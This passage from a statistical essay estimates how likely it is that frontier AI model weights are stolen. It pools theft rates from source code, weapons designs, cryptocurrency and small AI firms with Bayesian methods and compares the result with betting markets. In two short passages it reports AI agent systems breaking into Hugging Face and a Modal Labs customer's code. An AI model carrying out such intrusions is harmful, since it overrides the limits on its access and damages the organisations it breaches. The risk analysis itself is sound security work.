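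These are single numbers, but a prior is a whole distribution. The gamma distribution, which appeared earlier in the estimate from the developers' own record, has two parameters. The shape, *a*, acts like a number of thefts, and the rate parameter, *b*, acts like a number of firm-years. Its mean is *a*/*b*. In the example, class A has a gamma distribution with *a* = 3 and *b* = 60, and class B has one with *a* = 6 and *b* = 20. (To keep the numbers simple, neither includes the half a theft that the Jeffreys prior adds.)

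### Choosing the closest class

The simplest method is to use one class and ignore the others:

p(λ) = pⱼ(λ),

where pⱼ is the distribution from the chosen class. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, call the equivalent for a group of people, in which one member's opinion gets all the weight, an "expert rule" or "dictatorship".

This method assumes that the analyst can tell which class is closest and that the others would add nothing. It works well when one class resembles the new case much more than the rest do and has enough thefts to give a steady rate.

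Using a single class works badly when two classes fit about equally well. The 90% interval is 0.014 to 0.105 for class A and 0.13 to 0.53 for class B. The intervals don't overlap, and neither accounts for the chance that the analyst picked the wrong class. Weight theft probably has this problem, since weapons designs match it best on motive and source code is a better match on the kind of firm.

### Averaging the distributions

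The *linear pool* is a weighted average of the classes' distributions:

p(λ) = w₁p₁(λ) + … + wₙpₙ(λ),

where the weights add up to 1. Dietrich and List trace it to a 1961 paper by Stone, "or even Laplace", and *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) calls it the prevalent way to merge probability forecasts. SaferAI's method for modelling AI risk draws random samples from each expert's distribution and combines them. If every expert supplies the same number of samples, that amounts to a linear pool with equal weights.

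For weight theft, the natural reading is that one class is the right guide and each class's weight is the probability that it is the right one. With equal weights, the example has a mean of 0.175 and a 90% interval of 0.018 to 0.46. The distribution has two humps, one for each class, and only about 4% of the probability lies between 0.10 and 0.13. This shape is sensible if AI developers are like either the firms in A or the firms in B, but it is a poor description if they share some features with each, because a rate in between should then be likely.

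The linear pool has a property that *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) calls coherent marginalisation. If two events can't both happen, pooling their probabilities separately and adding the results gives the same answer as adding the probabilities within each class and then pooling. As Dietrich and List point out, this requires that each class keep the same weight across events.

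An analyst may well want to weight the classes differently for each type of thief, because weapons designs are a good guide to spies and cryptocurrency is a better guide to criminals. Suppose weapons designs imply a 10% chance that the next year's first theft is by a state and a 2% chance that it is by criminals, while cryptocurrency implies 2% and 6%. If each class gets 80% of the weight for the type of thief it predicts better and 20% for the other, the estimates are 8.4% for states and 5.2% for criminals, or 13.6% in total. Pooling the classes' totals of 12% and 8% with equal weights gives 10%. The analyst can avoid this contradiction by estimating separate theft rates for states and criminals and adding them, without pooling the totals.

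### Multiplying the distributions

The *logarithmic pool* is a weighted geometric mean:

p(λ) = c × p₁(λ)^w₁ × … × pₙ(λ)^wₙ,

where the weights again add up to 1 and the constant c rescales the result so that the total probability is 1.

De Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2015) show in *Choosing the weights for the logarithmic pooling of probability distributions* that logarithmic pooling averages the parameters of beta distributions, which describe proportions, and of gamma distributions. With equal weights, the example becomes a gamma distribution with *a* = 4.5 and *b* = 40. Its mean is 0.1125, slightly below the geometric mean of the two rates, 0.122. Its 90% interval is 0.042 to 0.21, and about a fifth of its probability lies between 0.10 and 0.13, compared with 4% for the linear pool.

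The logarithmic pool keeps only the rates that are at least somewhat plausible under every class, so one confident class can dominate. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) pools a probability of 0.1% with one of 50%. The logarithmic pool gives about 3%, whereas a simple average gives 25%. If one class has a rate of exactly zero, the pooled rate is also zero, because the pool multiplies the classes together. An analyst who treated the earlier AI models as a class with no confirmed thefts and a rate of zero would therefore conclude that theft is impossible. Starting each class from the Jeffreys prior avoids this, but causes a different problem when the analyst adds the classes up.

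The weights are also hard to choose. De Carvalho and colleagues compared three ways of weighting four experts, whose estimates of a device's chance of survival ranged from 70% to 95%. One method gave a single expert all the weight, another gave the same expert 96%, and the third weighted all four almost equally. The pooled distributions were still similar, which the team attributed to the experts' opinions not being radically different. The rates in the example differ sixfold, so an analyst can't assume that the choice of weights will matter as little there.

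The more serious objection is that agreement between classes does not narrow the pooled prior. If classes A and B had each recorded 3 thefts in 60 firm-years, the logarithmic pool would still be equivalent to 3 thefts in 60 firm-years. But these would be different thefts from different firms, so together they should count as 6 thefts in 120 firm-years.

According to Dietrich and List, if several experts have studied the same evidence and all arrive at 90%, the group should also say 90%. If each instead has separate evidence that raised a much lower starting probability to 90%, the group should give a probability above 90%, and it should multiply the experts' probabilities instead of averaging them. Thefts of source code and thefts of weapons designs are separate evidence. *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) makes the similar point that the standard argument for logarithmic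 pooling doesn't apply to data sets that don't overlap.

### Adding discounted counts

When the evidence is separate, the analyst can add the thefts and the firm-years, after shrinking each class by its discount α. This is the *power prior*, which the statisticians Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000 to bring old trial data into the analysis of a new trial. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials*, a re-analysis of two cancer trials, defines it as

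prior ∝ L(old data)^α × initial prior,

where L is the likelihood, meaning the probability of the old data at each possible value of the unknown quantity.

If weight thefts arrive at a steady rate λ and thefts in a class arrive at *m* times that rate, the likelihood of *k* thefts in *E* firm-years of that class is proportional to λ^k × exp(−λmE). The rate adjustment therefore multiplies the firm-years by *m* and leaves the number of thefts unchanged. Raising the likelihood to the power α then multiplies both *k* and *mE* by α.

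Combining all the classes with an initial gamma distribution, whose parameters are *a*₀ and *b*₀, gives another gamma distribution:

a = a₀ + Σαk

b = b₀ + ΣαmE

The prior mean is *a*/*b*. Each class can have its own *k*, *E*, *m* and α, as in the version for several old data sets in *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026). *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* gives the matching formula for patients who either respond to a treatment or don't. That formula adds the discounted numbers of responders and non-responders to the parameters of a beta distribution.

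In the example, with no adjustments and no initial prior, full counts give *a* = 9 and *b* = 80. Discounting both classes to 0.2 gives *a* = 1.8 and *b* = 16. The mean is still 0.1125, but the 90% interval widens from 0.059–0.18 to about 0.02–0.28. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) expresses the effect of discounting as an effective sample size, roughly the discount times the size of the old data set.

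Treating the classes differently changes the mean. If class B alone has a discount of 0.2, the mean falls to 4.2/64 = 0.066. If class B instead has an *m* of 2, because its assets are twice as easy to steal, the mean is 9/100 = 0.09.

The method assumes that all classes have the same underlying rate after the analyst's adjustments. That is hard to believe in the example, where class B has a quarter of the firm-years but six of the nine thefts. If the rates were equal, the chance of six or more thefts falling in class B would be about 1%. The interval from full counts, 0.059 to 0.18, contains neither class's observed rate. Discounting the counts widens the interval, but the assumption of equal rates still conflicts with the data.

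Adding counts also gives more influence to classes with more firm-years, whether or not they are relevant. The 0.1125 figure is a weighted average of 0.05 and 0.30 in which class A has three times the weight because it has three times the firm-years. An analyst who adds counts without considering relevance could let thousands of small cryptocurrency platforms outweigh ten large technology firms.

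### Giving each class its own rate

The *hierarchical model* drops the assumption of a single rate. Each class has its own rate, and these rates are random draws from a common distribution, as is the rate for AI developers:

kᵢ ~ Poisson(mᵢλᵢEᵢ)

ln λᵢ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

The number of thefts in class *i* varies randomly around its expected value, and the logarithms of the class rates vary around a centre μ with standard deviation τ. If τ is zero, all the classes have the same rate and the model reduces to adding the counts. If τ is very large, the other classes' rates provide almost no information about the rate for AI developers.

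Before seeing the counts, the analyst must have no reason to expect any class to have a higher rate than the others. The analyst therefore has to account for known differences, such as those in secrecy or file size, in *m* first.

This is the most realistic of the five methods, but it depends on knowing τ, and four classes are barely enough to estimate it. Even if an analyst knew the four rates exactly, and their logarithms had a standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval for τ would run from 0.57 to 3.7. A new class would probably have a rate within a factor of 3 of the centre if τ were 0.57, and within a factor of about 1,500 if it were 3.7. In the example, with two classes and few thefts, the interval for τ runs from about 0.3 to 40.

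Medical statisticians have the same trouble with rare diseases, which may have only two or three small trials. *Using phase II data for the analysis of phase III studies* (2016) notes that so few trials give little information about τ, so the analyst needs a prior for τ as well. The paper uses half-normal distributions, the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero. The median τ is 0.34 with a scale of 0.5 and 0.67 with a scale of 1. *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity* (2016) calls the choice of this prior critical when there are few studies, and considers a scale of 0.5 sensible for many medical applications. Polson (2011), in *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter*, argues for the half-Cauchy distribution as the default instead, which allows much larger values of τ.

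Thefts probably need a larger scale than drug trials do. A τ of 0.34 means that most classes have rates within a factor of 2 of the centre, and there is little reason to expect the theft rates of missile designs and bitcoin to be that close. A τ of 1, which allows a factor of 7.1, would be rare among trials but seems moderate here. The scale can also be too large. *Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases* (2016) tests its results with a prior that makes every τ from 0 to 4 equally likely, and calls this prior unrealistic in most cases because it puts half the probability on very large differences.

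The table shows the consequences for the example, with the centre of the distribution treated as known and set at 0.11, roughly where the model places it for any τ.

| τ | 95% range for the developers' rate | Mean rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.041–0.29 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.016–0.78 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.002–5.5 | 0.81 |

The mean rises with τ even though the centre does not change, because a few very high rates pull it up. At a τ of 2, the prior mean is almost one theft per developer per year, which the data do not support. An analyst who uses this model should check that the high end of the range is believable.

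Discounts and hierarchical models are closely related. *ANPP* (2024) reports that, for data with a bell-shaped distribution, certain power priors with a random discount match hierarchical models with a suitable prior on the spread. The formula for α in the previous section used a factor *f* within which the class's rate was probably right, and ln *f* plays nearly the same role as τ. An analyst who chooses *f* by judgement is therefore also choosing the spread by judgement.

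### Adding a record without thefts

The combined prior must then be updated with the developers' own record. Suppose the developers in the example have 20 firm-years with no publicly known theft, and half of all thefts become public. That record counts as 10 firm-years without a theft. It multiplies the prior probability of each annual theft rate λ by exp(−10λ), which barely changes the probability of low rates and nearly eliminates that of high rates.

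For a gamma distribution, the update adds 10 to *b* and leaves *a* unchanged. The posterior mean is 9/90 = 0.10 with full counts, and 1.8/26 = 0.069 if the counts are first multiplied by 0.2.

For a linear pool, the record also changes the weights on the classes. In the simplest version, the rate is either 0.05 or 0.30, with equal probability. The chance of no known theft is exp(−0.5) = 61% at the low rate and exp(−3) = 5% at the high rate. So the probability of the low rate rises from 50% to 0.61/(0.61 + 0.05), or about 92%, and the mean falls from 0.175 to 0.069. With full distributions instead of single rates, the low-rate class gets 88% of the weight and the mean is 0.062.

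The next table uses full distributions throughout, and applies the same discount to both classes before combining them.

| Method | Before the record | After, no discount | After, α = 0.2 | After, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A alone | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.027 | 0.019 |
| Class B alone | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.086 | 0.050 |
| Linear pool | 0.175 | 0.062 | 0.041 | 0.029 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.1125 | 0.090 | 0.050 | 0.032 |
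| Added counts | 0.1125 | 0.100 | 0.069 | 0.050 |

Before the record, an equal discount has no effect on the mean. Afterwards, it matters more than the choice between the three ways of combining the classes. Switching methods at a given discount changes the estimate by a factor of up to 1.8, while lowering α from 1 to 0.1 changes it by a factor of 2 to 2.8. (Choosing a single class matters more than either.)

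The discount determines how much past evidence is weighed against the developers' 10 firm-years without a theft. The two classes have 80 firm-years at full value and 16 at a discount of 0.2. At 0.1 they have 8, so the developers' clean record outweighs them. The gap between the estimates with and without a discount grows as that record gets longer. If it reached 40 effective firm-years, adding the counts would give 0.075 without a discount and 0.019 with a discount (α) of 0.1.

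Part of the difference between the methods comes from how much they discount each class's counts. A logarithmic pool with equal weights on two classes is identical to adding their counts with α at 0.5. With four classes, α would be 0.25, so an analyst who added a fifth would unintentionally lower α for the other four. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) describes a more general version with a base distribution and weights that need not add up to 1, so adding a class need not change the α of the others.

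The order of pooling and updating also matters when the classes are averaged. Updating classes A and B separately on the clean record and then averaging them with the original equal weights gives a mean of 0.121, while pooling first and then updating gives 0.062. The logarithmic pool gives 0.090 in either order, a property called *external Bayesianity*. Dietrich and List value it because otherwise someone could influence the result by choosing when to release information. An AI company that had suffered a theft could do this by timing its disclosure.

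*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* reports that no formula can have this property and also satisfy coherent marginalisation. It adds that some statisticians consider the conflict unimportant, because a group's pooled opinion is nobody's belief and need not behave like one. That argument doesn't apply here, because the analyst will use the prior as a belief. It is better to pool first and then update the weights on the record, as the rules of probability require if each weight is the probability that its class is the right guide.

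A clean record lowers the mean most when the hierarchical model's prior is wide. Before the record, a larger τ gave a higher mean. After it, the means with τ at 0.5, 1 and 2 are 0.096, 0.071 and 0.042. The order reverses because the record rules out the very high rates that had pulled up the mean and leaves the low ones in place.

### Can the record choose the discount?

Some medical methods estimate the discount α from the new data, which here would be the developers' record. Shen (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proved that these methods have two problems. As the data grow, the estimated α goes to zero if the old and new data differ at all, and it doesn't go to 1 even when they match perfectly. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) also makes the second point.

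The shortage of data on weight theft is a bigger problem than either result. In the example, the chance of a clean record is 35% if α is 1 and 42% if α is 0.2. A forecaster who thought the two discounts equally likely would, after seeing a clean record, put only 55% on 0.2. The discount therefore has to come from judgement about how relevant each class is.

Mixing the combined prior with a vague one is a partial safeguard. *From priors to performance* (2026), a comparison of medical methods, describes a version in which the new data update the weight on each part. If the developers' record conflicts badly with past thefts, the weight shifts to the vague prior, but it shifts slowly when there are only a few firm-years of data.

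The update also depends on the disclosure share, *d*. The calculation with single rates assumed that half of all thefts become public whether the true rate is low or high. But the rate might be high because spies steal often, and their thefts are the ones that stay secret. If *d* were 0.5 at the low rate and 0.1 at the high rate, the clean record would have a 61% chance at the low rate and a 55% chance at the high one. The probability of the low rate would then rise from 50% to only 52%, instead of 92%.

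### When the same attackers appear twice

Adding counts assumes that thefts are independent, but some groups steal from many kinds of victim. For example, an analyst who extended the source-code panel back to Google's 2009 loss might find that China was behind thefts of both source code and weapons designs. The SolarWinds operation reached thousands of organisations at once, so it could in principle have produced thefts in every class.

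Treating such thefts as independent makes the prior too confident. One correction is to count groups of related thefts. If there are *k* thefts in total and the groups have sizes c₁, c₂ and so on, the evidence is worth about

k² / (c₁² + c₂² + …)

independent thefts. Suppose that one gang committed two of the three thefts in class A and two of the six in class B, and that the other five thefts were unrelated. Then the nine thefts are worth 81/(16 + 5), or about 3.9. This is the same as an extra discount of 0.43 on both classes. The mean before the record is still 0.1125, but after the clean record it is 0.087 instead of 0.10.

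The analyst should apply this correction to all the classes together, because correcting each class separately would treat the gang's thefts in A and in B as the work of two gangs. If the gang has since been arrested, or is known to be interested in AI companies, the analyst should adjust the rate as well as widen the interval.

The same defender can also appear in two classes. Google's years since April 2022 count in both the source-code panel and the AI developers' clean record. No theft is counted twice, because Linwei Ding took files about chips and software, not model weights. But the strength of Google's security would affect both figures, so they are not fully independent evidence.

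Analysts can also easily count the initial prior more than once. If four classes each start from the Jeffreys prior and the analyst adds their parameters, the total includes two thefts that never happened, a large number compared with the three real ones in the source-code panel. Dietrich and List allow for shared background knowledge when they multiply probabilities. Here that knowledge is the initial prior, which should enter once, through *a*₀ and *b*₀.

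Expert opinion needs the most care because it overlaps with the other evidence. The security professionals in Dean's polls and the traders on Manifold had presumably heard of Lapsus$ and the Bybit theft, and they knew that no leading developer had announced a stolen model. Adding their forecasts to the counts as a fifth class would use the same thefts, and the same absence of announced model thefts, twice. Averaging the forecasts with the finished estimate is safer, because it doesn't treat two opinions based on the same events as stronger evidence than one.

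## What probability results, and which assumptions move it most?

For each class, the discounted-count method uses the number of thefts, the firm-years, a rate adjustment and a discount. The values below give a leading developer an annual theft rate of about 0.024, or one theft every 41 years. At that rate, the chance that at least one of five developers loses a model within three years is 29%. Several inputs are guesses, so the result is tentative. Readers can substitute their own values and redo the calculation by hand or with a calculator.

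### The inputs

The rate adjustment has two parts here:

m = d × h,

where *d* is the disclosure share and *h* is how many times harder it is to take a complete set of frontier weights than to take what the thieves took in that class. The discount follows from the factor *f* within which the adjusted rate is probably right, using the earlier formula α = 1/(1 + k(ln f)²).

*d* is 0.4 wherever thefts can stay hidden, which is close to the earlier guess that three of eight source code thefts were known. For weapons designs it could be higher, because the Pentagon's advisers knew of thefts that the public didn't, or much lower, if the former FBI official was right that the bureau sees 10% of such intrusions.

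- Source code has 3 thefts in 119 firm-years. Thousands of employees can open a firm's code, and part of it is enough for a thief, so *h* is 3. The firms closely resemble AI developers, so *f* is 2.
- Weapons designs have 5 thefts in 50 firm-years. An *h* of 5 assumes that one theft in five yielded a complete design. The data stop in 2013, so *f* is 3.
- Cryptocurrency has 3 thefts in 55 firm-years and a *d* of 1. Thieves copy little or nothing and can spend the money at once, so *h* is 3. Nobody can compare North Korea's need for cash with China's interest in models, so *f* is 3.
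- Small AI companies have one probable theft, from NovelAI, in an assumed 200 firm-years. They are easier to rob than a leading developer but less worth robbing, so *h* is 1 and *f* is 5.

The *h* of 3 for source code is a judgement, but it has some support from RAND, which notes that most uses of a model don't need flexible access to the full weights. A developer can therefore put the weights behind interfaces that resist copying, which would be impractical for code that programmers edit all day.

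| Class | Thefts *k* | Firm-years *E* | *m* | α | Counted thefts α*k* | Counted firm-years α*mE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | 3 | 119 | 1.2 | 0.41 | 1.23 | 58.5 |
| Weapons designs | 5 | 50 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 14.0 |
| Cryptocurrency | 3 | 55 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 36.3 |
| Small AI companies | 1 | 200 (assumed) | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 22.4 |
| Total | 12 | 424 | | | 2.87 | 131.2 |

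A recent breach shows how fuzzy the last class is. In October 2026, Fireworks AI, an American company that supplies AI infrastructure to more than 10,000 customers, found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. It first said it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models, but by 10 November it had changed its account. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, lists incomplete model weights among the customer data that the intruders accessed. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays Bloomberg, similarly mentions "partially created" models.

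The table leaves out Fireworks because incomplete weights don't meet the definition of weight theft. Counting it as a second theft would raise the three-year probability for five developers only from 29% to 31%, because the class is so doubtful that a second theft adds almost no evidence.

### From the counts to a rate

The calculation starts from the Jeffreys prior, which adds half a theft, once. The developers' own record comes last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* knew of no confirmed theft up to December 2025, and none seems to have become public since. With *d* at 0.4, the developers' 18 firm-years count as 7.2. The two parameters of the gamma distribution are then

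a = 0.5 + 2.87 = 3.37

b = 131.2 + 7.2 = 138.4

and the mean rate is 3.37/138.4 = 0.024 thefts per firm-year. The 90% interval runs from 0.007 to 0.049.

The developers' clean record lowered the mean only from 0.026 to 0.024. A clean record of 10 firm-years had much more influence in the invented example used to compare the pooling methods, because the classes in that example implied far higher rates and had fewer counted firm-years.

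### From one developer to five

If each of *n* developers has the same rate λ, the expected number of thefts over *t* years is *n*λ*t*. When thefts arrive independently and at a steady pace, the chance of none is exp(−*n*λ*t*), so the chance of at least one is

1 − exp(−nλt).

But λ is uncertain, so the analyst has to average this probability over the whole distribution of rates. For a gamma distribution the average has a simple form:

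1 − (b / (b + nt))^a.

For five developers over one year, *nt* is 5 and the probability of at least one theft is 1 − (138.4/143.4)^3.37 = 11%. The five are the companies Ro Khanna wrote to, and counting all of them assumes that Meta now has a leading model whose weights it keeps private. For a theft that becomes public, the rate is *d*λ, so *dnt* replaces *nt* and is 2 in this example.

| | One developer, one year | Five developers, one year | Five developers, three years |
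|---|---|---|---|
| At least one theft | 2.4% | 11% | 29% |
| Same, at the two ends of the interval for λ | 0.7–4.8% | 4–22% | 10–52% |
| At least one theft that becomes public | 1.0% | 4.7% | 13% |

The bottom row covers thefts that become public at any time, even years later. Suppose that every such theft took two years to come out, as the F-35 intrusions did. By the end of the third year, the public would know only about thefts from the first year, and the 13% would fall to 4.7%. (Thefts that have already happened could also surface in that time, and the table doesn't count them.)

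Putting the mean rate into 1 − exp(−*n*λ*t*) would give 31% for five developers over three years, slightly more than the correct 29%. The gap grows with the uncertainty about λ. If λ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, its mean is 0.1, which gives a 78% chance of at least one theft over 15 firm-years. But the chance is 0% if λ is 0 and 95% if it is 0.2, so the correct average is 48%. The mean rate gives too high a probability because a very high λ raises the expected number of thefts in proportion, including second and third thefts, while the probability of at least one can't exceed 100%.

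### Several thefts at once

The formula treats thefts as independent once λ is fixed, which is probably wrong for companies that share suppliers and enemies. The Fireworks breaches show how a breach at a supplier can spread to its customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that criminals attacked a cloud provider on 23 October and used it a day later to reach Fireworks' development machines. The software company Notion, a Fireworks customer, then had to warn its own customers. Leading developers also rent computers from a small number of cloud companies, so a thief who got deep enough into one might reach more than one developer's weights.

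One attacker can also move quickly from victim to victim. Fortune (2026) confirmed that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also breached a customer's code on Modal Labs, a cloud platform, during the same week. TraderTraitor stole money from both Bybit and Binance, and the FBI considers the Binance theft part of an ongoing campaign (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*).

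The estimate implies 0.12 thefts a year for five developers. If a third of those thefts came from campaigns that each robbed three developers, the expected number of thefts would stay the same, but they would bunch together. The chance of at least one theft in a year would fall from 11% to 9%, and the chance of two or more would rise from 0.7% to 1.6%. The one-third share is invented for illustration, but both chances would move in the same directions for any mixture of this kind. A government worried about one stolen model should therefore treat the 11% as slightly too high, and one worried about losing several models in the same year should not rely on the formula that assumes independent thefts.

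### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the next table changes one input and keeps the others fixed. The rows are ordered by how far the change moves the middle column from 29%.

| Change | Mean λ | At least one theft, five developers, three years | Such a theft becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.024 | 29% | 13% |
| Weights no harder to take than the other assets (*h* = 1) | 0.053 | 51% | 26% |
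| Attackers succeed twice as often | 0.049 | 48% | 24% |
| All thefts become public (*d* = 1) | 0.012 | 16% | 16% |
| LLaMA and Miqu count as thefts | 0.038 | 42% | 20% |
| One theft in five becomes public (*d* = 0.2) | 0.039 | 41% | 11% |
| *h* twice as high, except for small AI companies | 0.014 | 18% | 8% |
| Weapons designs count in full (α = 1) | 0.034 | 39% | 18% |
| No starting half-theft | 0.021 | 26% | 11% |
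| Small AI companies have 400 firm-years | 0.021 | 26% | 12% |
| Leave out weapons designs | 0.021 | 26% | 12% |
| Small AI companies have 100 firm-years | 0.026 | 31% | 14% |
| Leave out small AI companies | 0.027 | 31% | 14% |
| Cut every discount to 35% of its value | 0.028 | 31% | 15% |
| No discounts (α = 1 for every class) | 0.025 | 31% | 14% |
| Leave out cryptocurrency | 0.027 | 31% | 14% |
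| Leave out source code | 0.027 | 31% | 14% |

The estimate depends most on *h*, how much harder weights are to steal, which is also the input with the least evidence. Setting *h* to 1 assumes that a thief who can copy part of Microsoft's code could just as easily copy a whole frontier model, which seems too pessimistic. But a developer that lets hundreds of researchers download full copies would come close to that case, whatever its written policies. Only developers know how many of their staff can do this.

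Doubling the attackers' success has nearly the same effect. The developers' clean record comes mostly from before any such change, so the doubling applies to λ after it has been updated on that record. AI makes this a reasonable test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the July intrusion as driven "end to end" by an AI agent system. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) starts from a 25% chance that a criminal group without AI help succeeds in developing and deploying malware, and collects expert estimates of how that chance changes as models solve harder tasks. A doubling would take it to 50%. Developing and deploying malware is one step of an attack, and stealing weights takes several, so AI could more than double the success of a whole operation by helping a little at each step. Defenders use AI too, and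 Hugging Face wrote that it had detected and analysed the intrusion largely with AI of its own.

Doubling the number of attempts would have the same effect as doubling the success rate, but the public has little idea how many attempts there are. RAND cites a newspaper report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, but that figure includes every kind of target and covers only one country, fifteen years ago.

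Lowering the disclosure share *d*, the fraction of thefts that become public, from 1 to 0.2 raises the estimated chance of a theft from 16% to 41% but lowers the chance of a *public* theft from 16% to 11%. Most of the effect on public thefts cancels out, as it did in the estimate from the developers' record alone. The rest remains because the cryptocurrency class has a *d* of 1 throughout. The choice of *d* therefore matters much more to a security team than to someone who only wants to predict headlines.

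Counting the LLaMA and Miqu leaks adds two events and about three firm-years to the developers' record. The 42% in the table is hard to defend as a forecast of leaks because the other classes excluded them, so their low rates pull the figure down. Estimating leaks from the developers' record alone, with the Jeffreys prior, gives 2.5/21 = 0.12 a year and a 74% chance of at least one among five developers in three years. This figure is too high, since Meta and Mistral are in the record only because they had leaks. Both companies had also given the files to outsiders, and a developer that never does so has much less of this risk. Whether theft includes leaks could therefore matter more than any other choice here, but only for someone who hasn't decided that in advance.

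### Why the choice of class matters so little here

Leaving out any one class changes the three-year figure by at most about three percentage points. The adjustments account for much of this stability. The raw rates ran from 0.005 for small AI companies to 0.10 for weapons designs, but after dividing by *m* they run from 0.0125 to 0.05. Different values of *h* could easily widen the range again, and the choice of class would then matter more.

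Weapons designs are the exception. Using that class alone, plus the half-theft and the developers' record, gives a three-year probability of 47%, while using any one of the other three classes instead gives between 27% and 30%. Anyone who thinks that spies are the main threat, and that thefts from the Pentagon's contractors show what spies can do, has a reason to give weapons designs more weight. Counting them in full raises the estimate to 39%. But their firm-level count is the roughest of the four, since it assumes that each of the five largest contractors lost exactly one design in a decade.

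The discounts barely change the central figure but make it less certain. The cut to 35% in the table corrects for repeat attackers. If one state committed all five weapons thefts and TraderTraitor committed two of the three cryptocurrency thefts, the earlier formula counts the 12 thefts as 144/34 = 4.2 independent ones, which is 35% of 12. The 90% interval for λ then widens from 0.007–0.049 to 0.003–0.074. Without any discounts, it narrows to 0.015–0.038, which is far too narrow for an estimate that compares missiles with language models.

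These estimates change one input at a time, but several inputs could be wrong at once. With *d* at 0.2, *h* at 1 and attackers succeeding twice as often, the probability would be far above 51%. With *d* at 1 and *h* doubled, it would be below 16%. The record of past thefts rules out neither combination.

### The gap between this estimate and the betting markets

In late May 2026, Manifold traders gave a 41% chance that Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would disclose a theft of weights before 2027. The estimate here is 2.2% for a theft that becomes public, covering the same four companies and seven months. A 41% chance would require a true theft rate of 0.57 per firm-year, about 23 times the mean rate estimated here.

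Some of the gap comes from how the question is worded. It covers any proprietary model, however small or old, and a partial copy may count. The company only has to *believe* that someone stole the weights. These terms make a "yes" more likely than a theft as defined here. Other terms make it less likely. The company itself has to disclose the theft before the deadline, and an employee walking out with the files might not count as a cyberattack.

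Setting *h* to 1 roughly allows for the looser wording and raises the estimate from 2.2% to 4.8%. Doubling the attackers' success as well gives 9%. The wording and a big improvement in hacking together therefore explain less than a quarter of the market's price. One trader who bet against it pointed out that the market had been open for two and a half years without a documented theft, which is ten firm-years across four companies. At the rate implied by the price, the chance of going that long without one was about 10%, so the price makes sense only if the traders thought the danger had recently jumped. The price may also simply be wrong, since the market had only 36 traders and used play money.

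Three traders put the question *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a frontier developer* at 50%, which is even harder to reconcile with past thefts. The estimate here gives a 17% chance of a publicly known theft by anyone from five developers over the four years to 2030. The question is narrower because someone must name Russians as the thieves, though it also counts older thefts that come to light before the deadline.

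The Metaculus question *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier lab be stolen or leaked before 2030?* includes leaks, so the relevant estimates are the 42% and 74% obtained by counting leaks. The 13% estimate for public thefts uses a much stricter criterion.
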